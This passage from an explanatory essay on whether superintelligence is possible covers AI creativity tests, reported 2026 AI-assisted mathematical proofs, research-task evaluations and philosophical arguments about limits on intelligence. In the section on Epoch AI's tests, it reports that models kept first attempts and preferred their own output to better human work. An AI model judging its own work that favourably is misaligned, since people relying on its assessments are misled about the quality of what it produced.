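None of this makes human level a natural stopping point, because people face the same shortage of signals. Statesmen don't get a score for every decision, and a novelist may never learn which chapter put readers off. People still develop judgement from a few clear results, other people's reactions and a lot of reading. A machine could use far more of the same kinds of evidence, because it could read every review of every novel and follow thousands of projects at once. It would surpass us if it learned more from this evidence than we do, though poor evidence would probably make its progress slower and less certain than in mathematics.

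Skills may also carry over from subjects where a computer can check the answers to subjects where it can't. A model that has learned from proofs to notice a gap in an argument might notice one in a legal brief. If skills transfer well, reliable feedback in a few fields could improve a machine's work in many others. If they don't, machines may become far better than people at whatever a computer can check but stay much closer to the human level elsewhere.

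## How creative have AI systems proved in tests and in research?

Language models score higher than the average person on most short tests of creativity, but lower than the most creative people. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures. These proofs are much better evidence about superintelligence than the test scores, but almost all of them are in mathematics and computing.

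### Naming ten unrelated words

The psychologist Jay Olson developed the Divergent Association Task, which asks people to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. For example, *galaxy*, *velvet* and *hurricane* differ more than *cat*, *dog* and *hamster*.

A computer does the scoring. It represents each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, calculated from the contexts in which the word appears in a huge collection of text, and treats each list as an arrow in space. Words with similar contexts have arrows that point in similar directions. The score is

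score = 100 × average of (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the arrows for two words and the average runs over every pair. Only the first seven valid words count, which makes 21 pairs. Most people score somewhere between 65 and 90.

Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues in Montreal, working with Olson in Toronto, used this task for what was then the largest comparison of people and language models. They gave it repeatedly to several models, including GPT-4 and GeminiPro, and compared the results with those of 100,000 people, according to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*. GPT-4 scored above the average person, but the most creative quarter of people clearly outscored the models, and the top tenth did so by a wider margin.

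This looks less impressive than the result in Chen and Ding's *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (2023), where GPT-4 beat 96 percent of people. But they got that figure by having GPT-4 always choose its most probable next word, which makes a model give practically the same list every time, so the figure rests on little more than one list.

Repetition is a problem for the larger comparison too. GPT-4 put the word *microscope* in about 70 percent of its lists, and no word appeared nearly as often in people's lists. Each list is scored separately, so repeating a word across lists can't lower the score.

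Olson chose the task because people who do well on it also tend to do well on longer tests of writing and problem solving. The same may not be true of machines. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compared language models with two programs that have no creative ability. One picked words at random from a dictionary database, and the other picked words to suit the scoring method. Both outscored the language models. A list of random words is novel, but creativity also requires value.

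### Unusual uses for a rope

The Alternative Uses Test is a bit closer to real problem solving, since an answer must be something a person could do with the object. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave 14 language models both this test and the ten-word task. On alternative uses, every model scored higher on average than the average person, and GPT-4o and o3-mini did best. But only 0.28 percent of the models' answers reached the level of the top tenth of human answers. The same model could give both a poor answer and an original one to the same request.

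By definition, about one human answer in ten reaches the top tenth, so a person was roughly 36 times as likely as a model to produce an answer that good. A model can make up for this by writing more answers, since about 1,070 independent ones would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one in the top tenth. But if models return to the same few ideas, their answers probably aren't independent. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) studies this tendency by giving different models the same requests, such as to suggest creative uses for a rope.

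Haase and colleagues found no sign that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months, and GPT-4 did worse than in earlier studies. Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people or machines are more creative. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes these conflicts mainly to differences in method, and objects to treating humans as a single group when some are far more creative than others.

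The best-known comparisons also used old models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and o3-mini in January 2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the leading models of late 2026 with a human sample as large as Olson's.

Even an up-to-date result would leave out most of what makes creative work hard. Both tests take a few minutes, and neither requires anyone to choose a problem, work on it for months, abandon a promising approach or recognise which of a hundred ideas is the good one. A physicist with an average score may be better at physics than a colleague with a high score.

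### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to values of s where the sum itself doesn't settle down. The function equals zero at certain complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Some of these zeros are easy to find. Riemann thought that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2.

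Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is wrong by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, that error can't exceed about 1.1 million.

Human mathematicians had proved that about 42 percent of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are where Riemann thought. Earlier in 2026 an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI, raised this to more than two thirds. Lamzouri gave a talk on that result, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

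Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes who did what. The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed around 1969. Suppose a mathematician wants to show that an equation has few solutions. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution with multiplicity m, which means roughly that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there as well. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting multiplicity, so

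number of solutions ≤ d/m

and a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit. This works for a relative of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. But nobody can differentiate a whole number, so the original problem needed a substitute for multiplicity.

Alpöge had a plan for combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of which was already new. He also steered the work towards the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. This led to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, in which each link partly serves the function of multiplicity. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links, or a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He counted it among tens of such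 moments and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and nobody else was in a position to watch the collaboration. Even by his own account, he played a large part in it. He chose the problem and the approach, and may have been one of very few people able to do so. Claude seems to have supplied many of the steps that made the approach work.

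The proof therefore partly recombines existing ideas, as most great proofs do. Grigori Perelman proved the original Poincaré conjecture with a technique that Richard Hamilton had introduced twenty years earlier, and few people would call Perelman uncreative. Margaret Boden counts combining ideas as a form of creativity, and the hard part is finding a combination that works.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, points out that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance for decades as a test of AI. With earlier results, he thinks it was fair to ask whether AI companies were announcing only the problems that turned out to be easy for machines. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution around 2035.

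### A proof that nobody can read

Alpöge released the proof without a paper. It consists of 175,187 files of Lean code, or about 17 million lines.

A computer can check such a proof without any mathematician following the argument. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the result a day after its release. They confirmed that the code's final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, because a proof of a slightly different statement would not prove the hypothesis. They also confirmed that the code compiles, and ran the proof through several independent checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof.

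Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independent checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that it uses. The checker took less than 28 minutes on a machine belonging to Sutherland (2026) at MIT, whose *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* record each run, while a person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months.

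So mathematicians know the hypothesis is true, but most can't yet say why. Lean code spells out steps that a human author would skip, and most of the lines mean little on their own. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that Alpöge first justified the missing paper by saying it would run to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this number was a joke and the real length was about 60,000. He also said he had made the Lean version long on purpose, because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway.

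Some of the difficulty is therefore accidental. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. Its second version ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that he had taken from the Lean proof or left for later. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

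A proof can be unreadable because its ideas are beyond us or because nobody has tidied it up. This one was shortened quickly, which suggests that untidiness explains much of its length, so the length is not good evidence of superhuman depth. Mathematicians also value proofs for what they can learn from them, so a proof that taught nobody anything would be less valuable than a readable one. Such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still settle the question, and with it the many theorems that assume the hypothesis is true.

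### Two proofs in one day

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in the late 1970s, and people regarded it as an easier problem to solve before attempting P ≠ NP.

It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, they are

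determinant = ad − bc
permanent = ad + bc

The formula for the determinant of a larger table has plus and minus signs, while the formula for the permanent has only plus signs. For a 20 × 20 table, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can work out the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and Valiant conjectured that none exists.

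Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist at the University of Texas, compares the two results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Any method that computes the permanent of an n × n table by adding and multiplying needs at least

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

steps according to Anthropic's proof, where c is some positive constant. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker. A fast method would take n³ steps, or n¹⁰⁰, or some other fixed power of n. Here the power keeps growing with n, so it eventually passes any fixed number. It grows very slowly, and the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so a wide gap remains between what is proved and what is probably true.

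Anthropic says that Claude found its proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that the two companies published about four hours apart and that their proofs share some ideas but differ at important points. The same-day results suggest that the problem was within reach of the best models, and make it less likely that either proof depended on one gifted user.

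Zhang also reports that Tom Gur at Cambridge told *New Scientist* the work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, though Gur said it is not yet clear how widely the new tools apply. His comment is the clearest outside judgement so far that an AI proof contained more than a rearrangement of familiar methods. Varun Kanade at Oxford told the magazine that proving P ≠ NP itself will need new mathematics.

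### The cheapest network

On the same day as the two proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. Given the cost of each possible cable link between a set of towns, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all.

Fast methods have existed for a century, but theorists wanted one that takes time proportional to the number of possible links and makes no random choices. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan reached that speed, but their algorithm made random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close to that speed without them. Two years later Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm they proved was as fast as possible, but they couldn't work out how fast that was.

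Khanna, Putterman and Song's algorithm reaches the goal. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Their statement is good evidence about where the ideas came from, because researchers usually have good reason to claim more of the credit. It is harder to tell from the statement whether the ideas are new in kind.

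The practical benefit is small, because Chazelle's method was slower only by a factor that never exceeds about four for any network anyone could build. Even so, people who understood the existing techniques well worked on the problem for decades.

### Spheres that aren't smooth in the same way

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture came last, in six papers dated 4 December. Topologists count two spaces as the same if one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing. A stricter standard also requires the change to be smooth, with no creases or corners. Under the conjecture, any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere by the looser standard also matches it by the stricter one. An internal OpenAI model constructed exotic spheres, which are smooth spaces that match it only by the looser standard.

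According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the computer-checked Lean proof establishes that a counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers add arguments that the Lean proof does not cover, for instance that there are infinitely many exotic spheres.

People had already developed the tools and the general strategy. According to Yang Liang (2026) in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, the six papers total about 465 pages and use two existing bodies of theory. One is Khovanov homology, a way of telling knots apart that Mikhail Khovanov introduced around 2000, and the other is gauge theory, which grew out of physics. Michael Freedman and three colleagues used this strategy in 2010, when they tried and failed to find a counterexample with a close relative of Khovanov's method.

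The new part seems to be the construction of the spaces and the calculation that distinguishes them from the ordinary sphere. The Lean proof also uses a different argument from the main paper, so the model apparently found two ways to prove the result. Topologists have had little time to assess how original either is.

These results are new and valuable, so they refute the claim that machines can't produce important new work. The experts who had worked on these problems can't have supplied the answers, because they didn't have them. The theorems are just as new and valuable whether or not the systems had intentions or feelings.

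### Who had the idea?

A result may be less original than its finder believes if another group already has it and hasn't published.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted into a tool for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

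Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

If both accounts are true, Claude independently found what good specialists had also found, as often happens in science. The result would be evidence of expert ability, but not of anything beyond it. If the researchers at Anthropic steered the search towards the right place, the result would reflect their ability more than Claude's. Outsiders can't tell which happened without a record of the instructions the agents received.

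Mathematicians had a similar argument that month. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports rumours about the origins of a proof from OpenAI, which denied all the allegations. Such disputes are likely to become more common, because researchers now discuss unfinished ideas with the same systems that compete with them. But they affect credit for a particular discovery, and an unpublished solution is much less likely to exist for a problem as closely watched as the Riemann hypothesis.

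### Ordinary research

Proving a conjecture is unusual work because someone else has already stated the problem exactly and a checker can confirm the answer. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which is usually vaguer.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the first round of Epoch AI's test used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that most benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train models for them, so high scores can exaggerate what a model can do at work. The graders in Epoch AI's test applied the standards it expects of its employees, and the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

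*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

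Khanna, Putterman and Song credit GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas for their algorithm. So in the same month, one system produced a result that theorists had wanted for decades and failed to meet the standard for an ordinary research assistant. This fits the idea that models are strongest where they can tell whether they have succeeded, since writing more drafts doesn't help an author who prefers weak drafts to strong ones. It is hard to explain if creativity is a single quantity that a machine either has or lacks.

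AI models also did poorly on a more direct test of invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to find a new machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers. The models had never seen the paper, whose technique lets an AI teach itself from its own mistakes. They could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempt achieved 15 percent of the improvement reported in the paper.

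This is only one technique, and the comparison is demanding because Owen and Bye chose a paper that had succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget and a few days might not have matched it either. But a superintelligence would have to match such papers routinely, and these models didn't come close. As of late 2026, AI systems had outdone the best people on some of the hardest problems in mathematics but were still worse than competent employees at writing up what a set of data shows.

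### Could a machine have found general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of the same kind. Developers would train a model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cutoff year. By 1911 Einstein had already published the starting point for general relativity, the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over small regions. Riemann's geometry of curved spaces was more than fifty years old. A cutoff of 1904 would also remove special relativity and make the test far harder. Developers would have to keep out every later text, since a single modern footnote could reveal the answer. The surviving writing from before 1911 may also be too little to train a strong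 model.

If a model did propose a theory of gravity, it could test the theory against existing measurements, as Einstein did. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts more than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. General relativity accounts for the difference almost exactly.

Hassabis has also said that it is harder to come up with a great conjecture than to prove one. The 2026 results don't show that AI can do this, because people posed all of the questions. Riemann asked his in 1859 and Valiant his in the 1970s, and generations of mathematicians judged them worth the effort. In February 2026 Hassabis said that AI was not yet at the human level and still lacked consistency, long-term planning and the ability to keep learning after training. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came nine months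 later, which casts some doubt on how much those gaps limit a system in mathematics.

Few people could pass his tests either. Physicists knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for half a century, and one of them, Einstein, found the theory that explained it. A machine that failed to invent general relativity could still be a better physicist than almost everyone alive, but it would not be superintelligent, because a superintelligence has to exceed Einstein too.

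## Is human intelligence already close to the highest possible?

Someone can accept that machines will one day match humans and still doubt that they could go much further. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people can already understand anything that can be understood. Other writers think that minds differ in too many ways for any to be simply "smarter" than ours, that physical limits may keep any intelligence from rising far above the human level, or that people already do some tasks about as well as anyone could.

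### Can people understand everything that can be understood?

Deutsch has no doubt that machines could think. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, he argues that AGI must be possible, because a computer can in principle emulate anything that physical objects do. He believes the same property of computers prevents an AGI from being fundamentally more intelligent than a person. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues roughly as follows:

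1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out every computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a computer of this kind.
4. So people can think anything an AGI can, unless they lack the speed or the memory, and technology can supply both.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if our brains are only too slow or too small, computers can help, as pencil and paper always have. If the limit is something else, then Rees is claiming that part of the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers close to believing in the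 supernatural.

That reply depends on the assumption that nobody can explain what we can't. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't understand it. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers, and that nothing can be more than universal. But a computer that can run any program doesn't come with every program. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that a surgeon who could make intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect. So he thinks much of the difference between apes and people is in the software. If software matters that much, having universal hardware doesn't prove that our software is the best possible.

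Running a program is also different from understanding it. A participant in the forum discussion says that, with an endless notebook and endless time, he could probably calculate an enormous number by following the rules, but that this has little to do with understanding the result. Time also matters, because a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second does as much in one second as a person doing one operation a second by hand would do in 32 million years.

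Even if Deutsch is right that an AGI could differ from us only in speed and memory, it would be hard to deny that a fast enough one was superintelligent. A mind that did a century's thinking in a week would be about 5,200 times as fast as ours. If it started out as able as a good physicist, it could give a problem more thought in a year than one person could in 5,000 years.

Deutsch can't use the usual objection, that speed is no substitute for intelligence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes this objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), adapting an example from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in which a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Deutsch thinks every AGI would be a universal explainer, so in his view the comparison with a dog wouldn't apply.

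Deutsch answers that the technology that speeds up machines will speed up people. Patel doubts that anyone could easily expand a brain's speed and memory without limit, and nobody knows how to make neurons work thousands of times faster. If people handed their thinking over to computers, the computers would be doing the thinking. Bostrom also defines superintelligence by comparison with the best human *brains*, so if people had to attach machines to their brains to keep up, the machines would already have surpassed the brains.

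So Deutsch's thesis would rule out only a machine with thoughts that we could never have. It would still allow a machine that thinks the same sorts of thoughts much faster, or a million such machines working together.

The speed might be less useful than it sounds. Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Kelly, a writer on technology, points out that cells take days or years to show the results of an experiment, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. If a fraction f of a project's time goes on thinking, and a machine thinks s times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

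1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If researchers spend 90 percent of their time thinking and 10 percent waiting for experiments, a mind 5,200 times as fast would finish the same work in about a tenth of the time. If they spend half their time waiting, it would still need about half the time. These figures assume that the fast mind runs the same experiments in the same order, but a better thinker might need fewer experiments or run more at once. In mathematics there is almost nothing to wait for, so waiting would hardly limit the speedup. Kelly agrees that a very capable AI would speed up science.

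### Is there such a thing as "smarter than humans"?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the same essay under its other title, Kelly makes the more basic objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity like loudness. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is unintelligent in other ways. Kelly therefore thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects machines to exceed us in many kinds of thinking, but writes that "no one entity will do all we do better".

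Kelly and Deutsch can't both be right about the human mind. Deutsch thinks it is completely general, while Kelly thinks it is a very specific kind of mind that evolved to keep our species alive.

Kelly is probably right that intelligence has many dimensions, but a comparison doesn't need a single scale. If one student gets higher marks than another in every subject, we can say who did better without deciding how to weigh chemistry against French. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence works the same way, since it requires a machine to be much better than the best people in practically every field. The question is whether one system could be that good in so many fields.

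Kelly thinks no single machine could surpass people at every mental task, because engineers can't optimise everything at once. A penknife with twenty tools does each job worse than the proper tool. He also notes that after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Trade-offs of this kind only become unavoidable when a design is as good as it can be. Until then, it can be improved in every respect at once. A modern phone is faster than a desktop computer from 1990, stores more, weighs less and uses less power. Every gain in one kind of thinking would require a loss in another only if human brains were already at that limit.

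Programs are also far easier to combine than physical tools. A crane that could also do eye surgery would be impractical, but a computer can store a chess engine, a translation program and a proof checker, and run whichever one a task requires. If the best specialist programs outperform people at nearly everything, a system that chooses well between them does too.

In 2017, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel used evolution to argue for a conclusion similar to Kelly's. He asks us to imagine an organism that is fitter than every other organism in every environment. It would have to survive heat better than the bacteria in deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of killer whales. We can define such an organism, but it could never exist. Hoel thinks that superintelligence is impossible for the same reason and that specialists will always beat generalists.

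Hoel's comparison sets too high a standard for superintelligence, because his organism has to beat every specialist on Earth, while a superintelligence only has to beat people. A superintelligence could lose to a dedicated chess program and still play far better than the human world champion.

### No free lunch

Hoel drew on the no-free-lunch theorems, though he preferred a looser principle to the formal mathematics. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997. It concerns methods that search for a good solution by trying possibilities one at a time.

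If three closed boxes are each either empty or hold a coin, there are eight ways to fill them. Someone who opens the boxes from left to right finds a coin in the first box in four of the eight cases, within two boxes in six, and within three in seven. Opening them in any other order gives the same numbers, even if the second choice depends on what was in the first box. All search methods that never look in the same place twice do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

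This changes when some cases can't happen. If whoever fills the boxes always starts from the right, a person who opens the right-hand box first finds a coin immediately whenever there is one. Or suppose someone wants the highest of 1,000 points along a path that they know rises steadily to a single summit and then falls. Comparing two neighbouring points near the middle shows which half contains the summit. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the summit in about 20 measurements, while checking the points in order could take nearly 1,000.

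Almost all the problems the theorem averages over have no pattern. For example, a yes-or-no question about a string of 20 bits has about a million possible inputs, so a complete list of answers is about a million bits long. Fewer than one in 10³⁰ of the possible lists can be produced by a program at least 100 bits shorter than the list. For the rest, no method of learning helps much. But planets, proteins and customers follow patterns, so problems about them belong to the tiny fraction in which some methods are much better than others.

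The theorem also applies to people. Averaged over all possible problems, a person does no better than a lizard or random guessing. If this meant that no machine could be better than people at the problems we actually face, it would also mean that no person could be better than a lizard at them.

Hoel's looser principle is that real environments are varied and changeable enough to force similar trade-offs. We can test this because it is a claim about the actual world, and it has held up less well since 2017. In a later note, he accepted that single systems now do well at many tasks and said he expected AI of roughly human generality in his lifetime, though he still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

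In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that covers many kinds of problem without treating them all as equally important. An agent π gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, between 0 and 1. K is the environment's algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program counts for about a thousandth, and one with a 30-bit program for about a billionth, so simple, regular environments matter most.

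The measure does have a maximum. Hutter had already described an ideal agent, AIXI, that reaches it, but no real computer could run AIXI. The formula doesn't imply that people are near that maximum, and we would probably score badly, since many environments with short programs would require us to keep track of thousands of numbers at once.

The exact scores shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they depend on which programming language is used to measure a program's length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can make a good agent score badly. But Legg and Hutter's formula gives a meaning to "more intelligent across many kinds of problem", a phrase Kelly thinks is meaningless.

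### What limits brains, and what limits machines

"The Limits of Intelligence", a 2011 *Scientific American* article by the science journalist Douglas Fox, describes the physical limits on brains. Evolution could make a brain more capable by enlarging it, adding connections, speeding up its signals or packing in more neurons, but each of these changes has drawbacks.

Signals have to travel further in a larger brain. They travel faster along thicker axons, the fibres that carry impulses away from a neuron, but thick axons use more space and energy. In an axon without an insulating sheath, speed rises only with the square root of the width, so doubling the speed requires an axon four times as wide, with sixteen times the volume.

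Smaller neurons have a different problem. An impulse begins when tiny channels in the cell's membrane open, and heat sometimes opens one by accident. In a thick axon this doesn't matter, but in a very thin one a single open channel can set off a false impulse. Aldo Faisal and colleagues calculated in 2005 that an axon thinner than about a tenth of a micrometre would be too noisy to use. Some axons in the human brain are already nearly that thin.

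Machines have related problems, but the numbers are very different.

| Constraint | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Power | About 20 watts, from food | 946 megawatts for the computers at the Colossus 2 data centre |
| Size | The birth canal and the skull | Land, money and building permits |
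| Small parts | Very thin axons fire at random | Very small transistors leak current |
| Heat | Blood carries it away | Chips need fans or liquid cooling |

A signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In the same time, a signal in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres. So a machine the size of a small country could have no more delay between its parts than a brain does.

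Heat and power restrict machines, and chip designers spend much of their effort on both, but the ultimate physical limits are a long way off. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, which is 35 powers of ten above Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. Nobody could build Lloyd's computer, because it would have to convert its entire mass into energy, but a computer a trillion trillion times slower would still be more than 100 billion times faster than Carlsmith's estimate for a brain.

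Walsh thinks intelligence might have limits of its own, separate from the limits on computing. He compares them to Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many stable relationships a person can keep up. The estimate is between 100 and 250, and it is based on how the size of a primate's social group relates to the size of its brain. Nobody could have found this number by studying the physics of neurons. Intelligence may have similar limits that come from its complexity. Walsh sees no reason to believe that people are close to such a limit, but little reason to believe that it must be far above us.

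This is a fair point about how little anyone knows, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible. Walsh was arguing against a runaway explosion, and in the same paper he predicted that AI would exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. In his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy agrees that limits exist but suggests they may be too far away to matter. He adds that the constants of physics might change over time, which doesn't help his case.

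In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers listed such limits among several possible obstacles to superintelligence. He accepted that physics and computation may restrict how intelligent anything can be, but saw little reason to think that humans are near the top. Some evidence supports his view. People with very similar brains differ enormously in mathematical ability, and our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. It would be quite a coincidence if that growth had stopped just where further intelligence became impossible.

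Chalmers also argued that if each generation of AI can build a slightly better one, the process eventually reaches superintelligence. As Yampolskiy explains, this depends on a *proportionality thesis*, which is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Walsh doubts this. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the total might be

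1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

and the system never does better than double its original intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that some shrinking improvements add up without limit, such as

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

He is right, although this sum takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. So we can't tell from diminishing returns alone whether there is a ceiling.

Walsh also writes that we "only use a fraction of the capabilities of our amazing brains" and find this hard to change. He adds that electronic brains might get stuck in the same way. Even if he means unfulfilled potential rather than idle tissue, programmers can copy, edit and retrain a machine in ways they can't with a brain.

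### Tasks that nobody could do much better

Some tasks limit how well any intelligence can perform. A superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because perfect play leads to a draw. Yampolskiy's example is checkers, where a program can no longer improve once it has the perfect move for every position. Nobody can expect to predict more than half of a fair coin's tosses correctly.

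The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended this idea to more important tasks in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They thought there were relatively few real-world tasks in which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

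Forecasting shows clearly how a task can have a ceiling. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, somebody who says q when the true chance is p scores

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

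and lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and scores 0.21. A slightly worse one says 0.6 and scores 0.22. Most of the error comes from chance, and no amount of intelligence can remove it.

But the ceiling isn't fixed, because the true chance in this calculation depends on what the forecaster can find out. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Robert de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI forecaster that read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board and tracked the Pope's travels through Vatican newsletters. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, the company that built this forecaster, but a year earlier he thought such systems couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

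### Have machines passed human forecasters?

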